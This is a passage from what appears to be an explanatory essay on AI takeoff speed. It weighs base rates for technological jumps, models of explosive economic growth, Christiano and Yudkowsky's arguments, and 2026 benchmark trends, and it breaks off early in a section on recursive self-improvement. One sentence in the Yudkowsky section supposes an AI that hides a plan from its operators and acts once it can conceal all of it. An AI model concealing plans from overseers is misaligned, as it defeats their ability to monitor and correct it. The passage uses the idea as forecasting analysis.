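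For example, if one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has a single jump in 3,900 years, their rates are 1% and about 0.03% per year, which average to about 0.5%. Pooling the trends gives two jumps in 4,000 years, or 0.05% per year. The pooled rate gives enormous weight to ancient centuries with poor data, in which a jump could easily have gone unrecorded. The averaged rate gives a great deal of weight to short trends that happened to contain a jump. AI has a short, well-documented history, so the averaged rate is probably the better guide, though it is also more fragile.

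If r is the yearly rate, T the number of years and m the number of AI measures that matter, and jumps happen independently, then

P(at least one jump) = 1 − (1 − r)^(m × T)

Nobody has established how many AI measures matter. The table uses invented values of 1, 5 and 20 over a window of 20 years.

| Measures that matter | At 0.1% a year | At 0.02% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
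| 20 | 33% | 7.7% |

The figures in the lower rows are too high if the measures move together, as they often do. A new kind of AI system might set records in mathematics, programming and law on the same day, which would be one event. The window matters just as much, because sudden emergence requires a jump around the time AGI arrives. For five measures and a three-year window, the higher rate gives only a 1.5% chance of a jump.

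The frequency of jumps can also be measured per new record, or by their share of total progress, instead of per year. AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new records were robust jumps of over a hundred years' progress, and that such jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. These figures are compatible with a rate of 0.1% a year. Suppose a measure rises by 1 point a year for 900 years and also gains 150 points in one jump. The jump is one event in 900 years, a rate of 0.11% a year, but it accounts for 150 of the 1,050 points gained, or 14%.

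The right figure therefore depends on the claim. The yearly rate applies to the claim that a large jump will happen in the next three years. For the claim that the trend will pass the level of AGI in a large jump, whenever that happens, the share of progress made in large jumps is more suitable, because the question is whether one particular level falls inside a jump. The same data then give a prior of 14% instead of 1% or 2%. This treats the level of AGI as a random point on the trend, which somebody with a theory of how AGI will come about has no reason to accept.

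### Selected trends, missed jumps and measures that start from zero

Since people suggested most of these trends because they suspected a jump, AI Impacts regards its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by starting from a Wikipedia list of 50 technologies compiled for other purposes. It classifies 19 of them as discontinuous, 13 as possibly discontinuous and 18 as probably smooth. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had made a big jump.

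Its author guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50. He rounded this to 10% of technologies, with a yearly chance of about 1% for those that ever jump, or 0.1% overall. This matches AI Impacts' higher rate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he classified the technologies mostly by reading their Wikipedia articles and guessed the one-third. AI Impacts had examined seven of the technologies he thought had plausibly made a big jump and found large, robust jumps in three, which provides a small check on his guess.

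Other errors make the count too low. AI Impacts looked at some trends only over limited periods, and its robustness test removes jumps whose earlier data are too poor to establish a trend. The price of books fell sharply after the invention of printing, but it isn't on the list because the price history is short and uncertain. One commenter on the Wikipedia study complained more generally that almost anything looks continuous if one digs through enough archives with enough hindsight, even when it surprised everyone outside a small group of specialists.

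AI Impacts also leaves out measures that start from zero. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by the formula above. Counting such cases would make jumps universal and the prior useless. But leaving them out means that the base rate applies to the claim that AGI will bring a wholly new ability only if that ability also raises something people already measure, such as profit.

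Measuring jumps in years also makes large jumps look small when the underlying trend is steep. Another commenter considered a secret AI project costing about $1 trillion, at a time when the leading projects cost about $100 million. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing so quickly that this 10,000-fold increase in spending would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of trend, which is too little to count even as a ten-year jump. On a trend this steep, a low prior for hundred-year jumps gives almost no reassurance about how abruptly AI's abilities might change.

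### Growth of the world economy

Explosive growth usually means growth in world output of 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Recent history offers little support for expecting it, since income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output has accelerated over thousands of years. In the estimates he uses, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

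Hanson interprets this history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a roughly steady growth rate. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months, which is the basis for his forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks to months.

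Two transitions are very few to generalise from, and they leave the timing of another very uncertain. Two in about 12,000 years is a rate of 1.7% per century. But if one counts doublings of the economy instead of years, another transition this century would not be surprising. Farming lasted about ten doublings, and an economy that doubles every 15 years doubles ten times in 150 years.

The economist David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, instead fits the whole history with one accelerating curve. In the simplest version of such a model, the growth rate rises with the level of output Y:

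growth rate = a × Y^b

where a and b are positive constants. Solving this equation gives

Y = [a × b × (T − t)]^(−1/b)

and a growth rate of 1/[b × (T − t)], where t is the date and T is a fixed date in the future. Growth doubles each time the remaining time halves, and output becomes infinite at T. This is hyperbolic growth. Roodman's curve reaches infinity by 2047, and his model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

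Output cannot become infinite, but a model can be useful well before the point where it breaks down. The more serious problem is that world output has grown more slowly since 1960 than the model would have predicted. Davidson attributes this to a change in family size. Before about 1880, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas and therefore more output. After that, people in richer countries had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people.

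Garfinkel has questioned whether the smooth acceleration happened at all. Much of the case for a single curve depends on estimates of output in ancient times, which are very uncertain. He suggests that growth may have risen in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900, with perhaps an earlier step when farming began. Growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's model implies, which suggests a step. A finding by the economist Michael Kremer supports continuous acceleration. He compared five regions that had been isolated from each other for thousands of years, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. There are 120 ways to rank five regions, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but Eurasia may have had both more people and better technology because it had a better supply of plants and animals to farm.

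Taken literally, Roodman's curve gives about a 90% chance of explosive growth by 2065. Davidson cites a survey of economists about growth up to 2100 and thinks their answers imply a probability of well under 1%. But the economists were not asked about extreme outcomes or prompted to consider AI. Davidson suggests that someone who trusts neither theory still should not rule out another acceleration, because growth has repeatedly risen far above anything seen before.

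### A new growth rate without a jump

A low prior for jumps doesn't conflict with a fairly high prior for explosive growth, because a jump is a change in the level of a measure and explosive growth is a change in its slope. AI Impacts' own formula shows how far apart they can be. Suppose world output has been growing by 3% a year and suddenly begins growing by 30%. The first year of faster growth is worth

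log 1.30 / log 1.03 = 8.9

years of earlier progress. Subtracting the year that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of 7.9 years, which is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The second year is also below it, and from about the third the team would treat the faster growth as a new trend. The greatest acceleration in economic history could pass without a single recorded jump.

This depends on having yearly figures, because sparse data can make a change of slope look like a jump. With one figure every five years, the first would show 44 years of progress, a discontinuity of 39 years.

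That may partly explain a pattern in the technology trends. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, jumps and accelerations are distinct but correlated, and someone who sees a jump in AI progress should also think it more likely that progress will remain faster afterwards.

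### Estimating the chance of something unprecedented

Neither AGI nor explosive growth has ever happened, so there are no successes to count. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any trials every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

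In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applies this to AGI, treating each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures, which covers the years to 2036, was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, leaving a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Davidson considers this far too high. Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years, which would have been unreasonable to believe in 1956. The result also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83%, and with one-month trials, it rises to 99%.

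He therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, 1/N, based on how long comparable projects have taken. In the simplest version, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the same cancellation of fractions gives

P(success within the next k trials) = k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Davidson prefers an N between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300. The central value gives a probability of 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4%, for AGI by 2036. He also counts trials by the work of researchers and by computing power, both of which have grown quickly. He weighs the results together to reach 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

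These figures are about when AGI will arrive, but the formula can also give a prior for explosive growth. If each year from 1901 to 2025 counts as a failed trial, for example, the chance of explosive growth in the 75 years to 2100 is 75/499, or 15%, with N = 300. With Laplace's N = 2, it is 37%. A long run of failures has less effect if success seemed unlikely from the start. With N = 300, 125 years without explosive growth reduce its yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 425.

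The estimate now depends on N, and the evidence for its value is weak, as Davidson admits. One of his reference classes is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. That alone would suggest an N of about 76, but the list leaves out projects that never succeeded, so it has much the same bias as a list of suspected jumps. A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, objects that a "first trial" at building AGI isn't a clear enough event to have a probability. Davidson also deliberately leaves out how close current systems are to AGI, so his result is only a starting point, and AI progress since 2021 provides a good deal of evidence to add to it.

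### Ordinary inventions and the choice of reference class

Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all spread during the century and a half in which the richest economies grew at a steady 2% a year. Each transformed work, but none lifted growth above its trend for long. If AI is another invention of this kind, we should expect it to keep growth going rather than multiply it by ten. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been ten technologies of comparable breadth since 1870 and that none raised trend growth. Laplace's rule of succession would then give the next one a 1 in 12 chance, about 8%, of raising it at all.

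Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who have reviewed the arguments about explosive growth, reply that electricity and computers made workers more productive but didn't let anyone build more workers. If AI can do the work of people, investment can multiply labour just as it multiplies machines. More output would then pay for more labour, as higher output once led to larger populations. Davidson makes much the same argument, and says that in this sense he is predicting that "this time will be the same".

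A technology belongs to several reference classes, each with its own base rate, and probability theory doesn't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class fits AI better but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only AI, so it has no past cases from which to estimate a base rate.

Knowing more about a case can make its base rate irrelevant. Based on the average rate across cases such as bridges, books and cotton gins, a speed record for carrying weapons across the Atlantic had about a 0.1% chance in any year of making a robust hundred-year jump. But Grace points out that someone watching rockets in the early 1950s could have forecast the jump of 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, many times the speed of any aeroplane that could make the trip. Rockets were improving faster than planes,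 so the record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range.

"AI is different" can be this sort of knowledge, but often it is only an excuse to ignore an inconvenient base rate. Every invention differs from the others in some way, and enthusiasts for electricity could have made the same claim. A difference justifies changing the prior if it mattered in past cases, or if there is a mechanism that one can check. It also has to lead to another estimate. Someone who says that no precedent applies to AI cannot use history to argue for or against a fast takeoff.

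Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, the 16 that concerned features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Features that aren't the main purpose of a product seem to jump more often than measures of overall performance. There is therefore better precedent for a jump in some narrow aspect of AI than for a jump in its general usefulness.

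Erdil and Besiroglu's reply does fairly well by this standard. It depends on a specific property of AI, the ability to replace human labour, and for a long period, rising output did increase the supply of labour. The reply would be wrong if AI automated most tasks but left a few essential ones to people, and we can look for signs of that. Its main weakness is that the supporting history is mostly from before 1880, so the argument relies partly on the early data Garfinkel distrusts.

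A reader can weight several reference classes instead of choosing one. As an example with invented weights, ordinary inventions could get 60%, with a prior of 8% for explosive growth, and periods in which labour could multiply could get 40%, with a prior of one third. The combined prior is then 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 33%, or 18%. Davidson puts the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which together make over 10%. The second estimate is usually more relevant, since the question of takeoff speed only arises if such AI is developed.

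A consideration that determined the choice of reference class cannot be counted again as a separate argument. If a reader has raised her prior from 8% to 18% because AI could replace labour, she cannot also multiply her odds by a likelihood ratio for the same argument.

### The same evidence with different priors

This history might support a prior of about 1% for a robust hundred-year jump within a few years of AGI, and 10% for explosive growth this century. Someone who finds the accelerating curve persuasive could easily start at 40% for explosive growth. The table shows how far evidence of a given strength would move each prior.

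| Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 10% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 53% | 87% |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the most sceptical reader from 1% to about 9%, just below the 10% at which the middle reader started. To reach 50%, a reader who starts at 40% needs a ratio of only 1.5, while one who starts at 10% needs 9 and one who starts at 1% needs 99. Four arguments with a ratio of 3 each would bring the most sceptical reader from 1% to 45%, but only if the arguments are independent, so that their ratios can be multiplied to give 81.

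## Arguments for and against a sudden jump in ability

People have offered far more than four arguments for a jump, but a long list only helps if its arguments have likelihood ratios well above 1. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, started collecting them because many existed only in private conversations. She found none of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her. Christiano had the same idea independently, and *Takeoff speeds* came out on the same day as her post. AI Impacts' list, which grew out of her collection, has ten arguments, not counting the argument that AI will speed up its own development.

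### The base-rate test

AI Impacts applies the same test to several of these arguments. If an argument applies just as well to most other technologies, and most other technologies don't jump, it gives no reason to put the chance of a jump in AI above the base rate. A feature that every technology has is present whether or not a technology jumps, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

The test is less fair when technologies share a feature to different degrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 technologies has some threshold above which it becomes much more useful. For 900 of them the threshold is small, and 1% of these jump. For the other 100 it is large, and 20% jump. In total 29 jump, so the base rate is 2.9%. Learning that AI has a threshold leaves its probability of a jump at 2.9%, but learning that the threshold is large raises the probability to 20%, which multiplies the odds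 by about 8. Someone who says AI has a threshold may well mean an unusually large one, and pointing out that all technologies have thresholds doesn't answer that argument.

The test also assumes that the base rate includes the jumps the feature causes, but the base rate may leave out jumps that are hard to measure or that start from zero.

### Human evolution and brain size

The argument from evolution has four steps:

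1. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
2. The two lineages separated only about seven million years ago, so the differences in design must be small.
3. Small changes to the design of a mind can therefore bring enormous gains in ability.
4. AI developers will come across such a change, and AI's ability will jump when they do.

Astral Codex Ten scales the seven million years to the history of AI. Complex animals have been evolving for about 500 million years and AI research began in the mid-1950s, so the equivalent period in AI's history is about one year.

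AI Impacts and Christiano both dispute the last two steps. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it is unclear whether early humans were much better at those than other apes. If it had selected for science and technology, it would probably have produced chimp-sized brains that were somewhat worse at them than ours are. AI companies select for usefulness, so they should find the equivalent of those weaker minds first.

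Christiano adds that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let H be the claim that small design changes will bring leaps in AI even when developers are trying to make it useful. Let E be the human leap, and let S be his story that evolution was selecting for something else. If S makes a leap like E certain whether or not H is true, then

P(E | not-H) ≥ P(S | not-H)

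Since P(E | H) cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / P(S | not-H). In a hypothetical example, a reader who gives S a 50% chance if H is false can at most double her odds on H, while one who gives it 10% can multiply them by up to 10. Yudkowsky objects that stories which explain away a few awkward cases often deserve a low prior, so the two men disagree about how plausible S was to begin with.

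Yudkowsky also points out that evolution selected human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, not for nuclear engineering, yet humans can do it. There must therefore be designs in which a modest change opens up many skills at once. A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that such changes probably existed, and says the question is whether people would fail to find them in AI. Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead and copy good ideas from other designs. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. The human case is good evidence that simple, general improvements exist, but rather weak evidence that AI companies will overlook them until late.

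Another objection is that much of the human advantage may come from groups. Yudkowsky (2013) raises it himself in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so their success may owe a lot to crossing a single threshold, the ability to accumulate knowledge. An AI trained on human writing starts past that threshold, so it can't get the same jump by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed it, since AI systems could copy whole skills to each other. But he admits that the first 1% of this ability might be worth more than the rest.

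A related argument is that if humans are mostly apes with bigger brains, AI might improve disproportionately with more computing power. AI Impacts answers that if computing power were so effective, developers would already be using as much as they could afford, so a jump would require the extra hardware, or its benefits, to become available suddenly. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. A brain 25% larger than average doesn't automatically bring superintelligence, because some people have one and aren't superintelligent.

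AI Impacts would take both arguments more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at something evolution was plausibly selecting for, and if this advantage explained human success better than shared knowledge does. It would also want to know how much particular skills improve with brain size.

### One simple algorithm

If intelligence is simple, researchers may discover it in very few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step will bring a lot of progress. Those who think it is simple point out that evolution found it fairly quickly. Some also suspect that the mental moves needed to play Go would be enough for many other kinds of intellectual work.

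AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. A defender of the argument would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that AI Impacts' survey missed. This is a reasonable use of the base-rate test, though nobody has a good way to rank inventions by simplicity.

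A more specific problem is that the algorithm may already exist. If deep learning is the simple idea, further progress would come mostly from more hardware and adjustment, and would normally be gradual. Large language models are some evidence for this, since developers have improved them for years by training similar designs with more data and computing power. Christiano also doubts that even important insights show up as jumps. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that the effect of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, is hardly visible on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that such graphs can be smooth, but argued that nobody could reproduce modern results without the underlying insights.

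### Thresholds

AI's technical abilities could improve smoothly while its economic value, or its ability to seize power, changed suddenly. Similarly, a boat that gains a little range every year will one day be able to reach an island that was out of range the year before.

AI Impacts answers with an example. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make a gun that reaches that speed. If they succeed, buyers get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly jumps.

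But the speed of bullets may jump from 100 to 500. The same economic pressure that smooths out value for money can make a technical ability less smooth, so this reply should only partly reassure people who worry about what an AI system could do, whatever it costs. The reply also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is, because otherwise they can't spend in advance to reach it. Gwern, a writer on AI quoted in Astral Codex Ten, notes that even researchers who believed in scaling could not have said in 2015 how large a language model had to be before it became interesting.

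AI Impacts adds that a general point about thresholds would not explain why AI in particular should jump. The proposed explanation is that AI competes with humans. People do nearly all of the world's cognitive work, so going from slightly worse than people to slightly better might take an AI from being worth little to being worth an enormous amount.

How suddenly AI would take over tasks depends on how much the ability they require varies. As an invented example, suppose AI's ability rises by one point a year. If the levels required by 100 tasks are spread evenly across 50 points, AI takes over two tasks a year. If 80 of the tasks fall within a single point, AI takes over those 80 in one year while improving at the same rate. AI Impacts expects the first pattern, because people differ in skill and machines are better at some tasks than others. Evidence that people differ very little in some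 ability that matters for almost every task would change its view.

### Copies, first versions and uneven skills

The other five arguments need less space.

| Argument | Reply | What would revive it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying: once one AGI exists, making many more is easy | Most products are cheap to copy, and the copies replace slightly worse ones | Some other large jump, which copying could amplify |
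| Training against running costs: hardware that can train an AGI can run a vast number of them | The same as for cheap copying | A first AGI already far better than the software it replaces |
| Starting high: AGI may begin at a high level on some wholly new measure | If the new ability mattered, it would also raise something people already measure, such as profit | A counterexample, or evidence that valuable technologies tend to start high |
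| AlphaZero: a single DeepMind program learned several board games, which may have been a jump | One jump among many areas of AI says little about the others, and perhaps nobody had been trying to improve that measure | A large recent jump on a measure that people had been working on |
| Uneven skills: an AI good enough to replace a person will be far better than people at some things | This happens whenever one process replaces another, and people can use the machine's strengths earlier | A pattern of such jumps elsewhere, or a reason why people and AI cannot combine their strengths |

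The training argument can be illustrated with numbers, again invented. If training an AGI takes as much computation as running one copy for a million days, and a data centre finishes the training in 100 days, it can then run 10,000 copies at once. That would be a shock if the previous best system could do little, but would change very little if that system was only slightly worse and already had 9,000 copies at work. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump in ability but hardly cause one, which seems right.

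The reply to the argument from uneven skills is weaker, as AI Impacts partly admits. A person can use a computer's knowledge of the roads but can't work at its speed. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. If an AI does nine of them in a minute each and a person does the tenth, the job takes 69 minutes instead of 600. Once the AI can do the tenth step just as quickly, the job takes 10 minutes, so one more skill makes the work nearly seven times faster. This is true of automation in general, but machines have rarely been able to do every step of an intellectual job.

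### Weaker versions come first

Christiano also argues directly for gradual change. For most things people try to make, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. Merely very powerful AI should therefore exist, and already be transforming the world, before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI.

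Christiano's argument against a sudden jump is partly economic. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasons, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could radically transform the world. That investor would have earned extraordinary profits for six months.

Christiano names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample, but thinks the jump had special causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives, with nothing in between. A chain reaction also needs a large minimum amount of material, and explosive power matters a lot in war.

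A weaker version came first in this case too. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite into a pile and slowly withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the number of neutrons rose a little after each adjustment and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky adds that about 0.6% of the neutrons appear only after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the 2021 exchange he conceded that an almost critical pile came before the critical one, but only by about an hour.

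Christiano's argument assumes that a weaker version of a technology would be nearly as useful, but this was not true of nuclear piles. People could easily build a pile that was not quite critical, but it was useless as a source of power. The argument holds only if an earlier version is useful and arrives early enough to affect the world before its successor does.

Whether even the atomic bomb counts as a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found a jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious one in cost-effectiveness. American aircraft had already burned much of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries, though this took a very large raid. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, said in a later conversation in the same series that physicists had good reason to expect a jump in explosive power because the bomb used entirely new physics. He saw no comparable reason to expect one in AI.

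### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence is the comparable reason to expect a sudden jump in AI ability. To get around the reference class problem, he asks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* what causes ability to grow. He argues that evolution doesn't seem to have taken ten times as long to make each further improvement in human ancestors' brains, even though it works by random mutation and cannot plan.

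Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had been worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with 19% should have led it to shrink. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Finally, people do science with brains that evolved for quite different tasks, and psychologists have found many flaws in how they reason. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason why intelligence should become much harder to improve just above the human level.

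If all this is right, AI can go far beyond people without enormous effort. But that could happen through a steep, steady climb as well as a sudden jump. To argue for a jump, he needs a further claim, which he made in an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021). He argued that smooth progress in technology need not produce smooth progress in what the technology can do or in its effects.

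A system built on 19 of 20 necessary insights may have much less than 95% of the ability of one that has them all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend of progress in computer Go. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI's incentives can also change suddenly. An AI that could hide only 95% of a plan from its operators would expect to be caught and do nothing, but a slightly better one that could hide the whole plan might act.

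He also thinks Christiano's scenario is oddly specific. It requires an AI general enough to double world output in four years, but not general enough to lead to something far more powerful in that time. Firms and regulators would also have to adopt it quickly. This is a strong objection to a four-year doubling in world output, but a weaker one to the claim that AI's abilities will grow gradually, since that could happen even if regulators blocked every useful product.

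Christiano's main answer is that such gaps appear in areas that few people are interested in. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, Christiano replied that too few people had been interested for anyone to fill in the intermediate steps, and that he would expect far fewer such surprises in a field worth trillions of dollars.

### Where their predictions differ

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect many trends to stay smooth for now, so most observations have a likelihood ratio close to 1. They later found a more useful disagreement when discussing EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames each. Yudkowsky first suggested the result might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that it needed perhaps a quarter as many frames as earlier methods, on a benchmark that few people cared about and that had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next.

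He did agree that his view depends on AGI coming from a crowded, well-funded line of research. A major application that came from a clever idea in a neglected field would surprise him. Yudkowsky thinks people can overlook valuable ideas for a very long time, even in important fields, so he would be less surprised.

Christiano also complained that isolated surprises cannot settle much. Suppose, to use invented figures, that he gives some kind of leap a 10% chance each year and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. A year with a leap doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. A year without one multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so six years without a leap almost cancel one year with a leap. Anyone who remembers the leaps and forgets the quiet years will drift towards Yudkowsky's view even if Christiano is right.

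Christiano and Yudkowsky registered one forecast on which they differed. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 competition, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported such scores in July 2025, so the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster should roughly double. (Christiano had given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.) The result is much weaker evidence about sudden jumps, because a smooth trend steeper than Christiano expected would also have produced it.

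### What benchmarks have shown since 2025

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score was 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Just before Astra's release, Epoch estimated the trend at 14 points a year. Thirteen months at that rate would have taken the score from 150 to about 165, so Astra was roughly two points, or seven weeks, ahead of trend. Epoch also found that the index began to rise nearly twice as fast around April 2024, but this was a change in slope rather than a sudden jump in the score.

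ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that people can solve but AI systems at first could not. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March. *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model of that name in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for Astra in September. Astra's score is from the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models on equal terms.

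AI Impacts' method gives no reliable size for this leap, because the test is new and has no established trend. If we treated the gain from March to July as the trend, Astra would be about three months ahead of it. The shape of the progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a steadily improving player's chance of success in each environment follows the usual S-shaped curve for exam questions, then the log odds of success, ln[p / (1 − p)], should rise in a straight line.

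| | Best score | Points gained per month | Log odds | Log odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.5% | | −5.3 | |
| July 2026 | 30.2% | 7.4 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | 24 | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The speed of progress after July more than tripled in percentage points but hardly changed in log odds. Three scores from two companies are too few to establish either trend, and the S-shaped curve behind the log-odds comparison is an assumption. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model, since Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with features OpenAI had designed to manage its context.

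Whether progress looks sudden depends mostly on how it is measured. An index that averages many tests will hide a leap on one of them, while a new test built around what AI cannot yet do is likely to show a leap once AI can do it. The index better matches the claim that AI's general ability will jump, but it would be the wrong measure if current systems were only one skill short of AGI.

Yudkowsky would say that neither measure helps much, because nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano replies that his critics should name a measure they do care about, such as the money AI earns, and he will predict gradual progress on that too. This is a fair challenge, but the ability people most want to forecast may still have no useful measure until an AI has it.

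Suppose that a steady index has a probability of 0.8 if AGI will arrive gradually and 0.6 if it will arrive in a jump, since Yudkowsky also expects many smooth trends before the end, and that a rapid rise on some prominent new test has a probability of 0.7 if arrival is gradual and 0.8 if there is a jump. The likelihood ratios for a jump are then 0.75 and 1.14. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they lower a 10% probability of a jump to just under 9%. These probabilities are invented, and somebody who thinks ARC-AGI-3 captures the missing part of general intelligence would choose very different ones. In its discussion of AlphaZero, AI Impacts set the condition of a large jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't yet meet that condition, because nobody had a record of progress on the test before March 2026.

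## Arguments for and against AI speeding up its own development

Takeoff could be fast even if AI's abilities never jump. If AI systems do the work of AI researchers, each improvement helps to produce the next, and progress could stay smooth while becoming extremely steep. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The argument has three premises:

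1. AI will be able to do AI research.
2. More research will produce better AI, which can then do more research.
3. Each improvement will add more to research than it adds to the difficulty of finding the next one.

Good takes the last premise for granted when he writes "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that even full automation of AI research might not lead to an explosion. Ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or something other than thinking may limit the pace of research.

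### The condition for acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) reduces the premise about difficulty to one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles each time the cumulative research on it doubles. Software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking, by running either more copies or better ones. The paper holds hardware fixed to see whether better software would be enough by itself.

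Let S be the level of software and R the total research to date. If AI does all the research, the hardware supports a number of AI researchers proportional to S. In suitable units,

dR/dt = S and S = R^r

which together give

growth rate of S = r × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up as software improves if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

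Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. The table shows what happens next if each doubling takes 3, 2 or 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
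| Below the threshold | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| At the threshold | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
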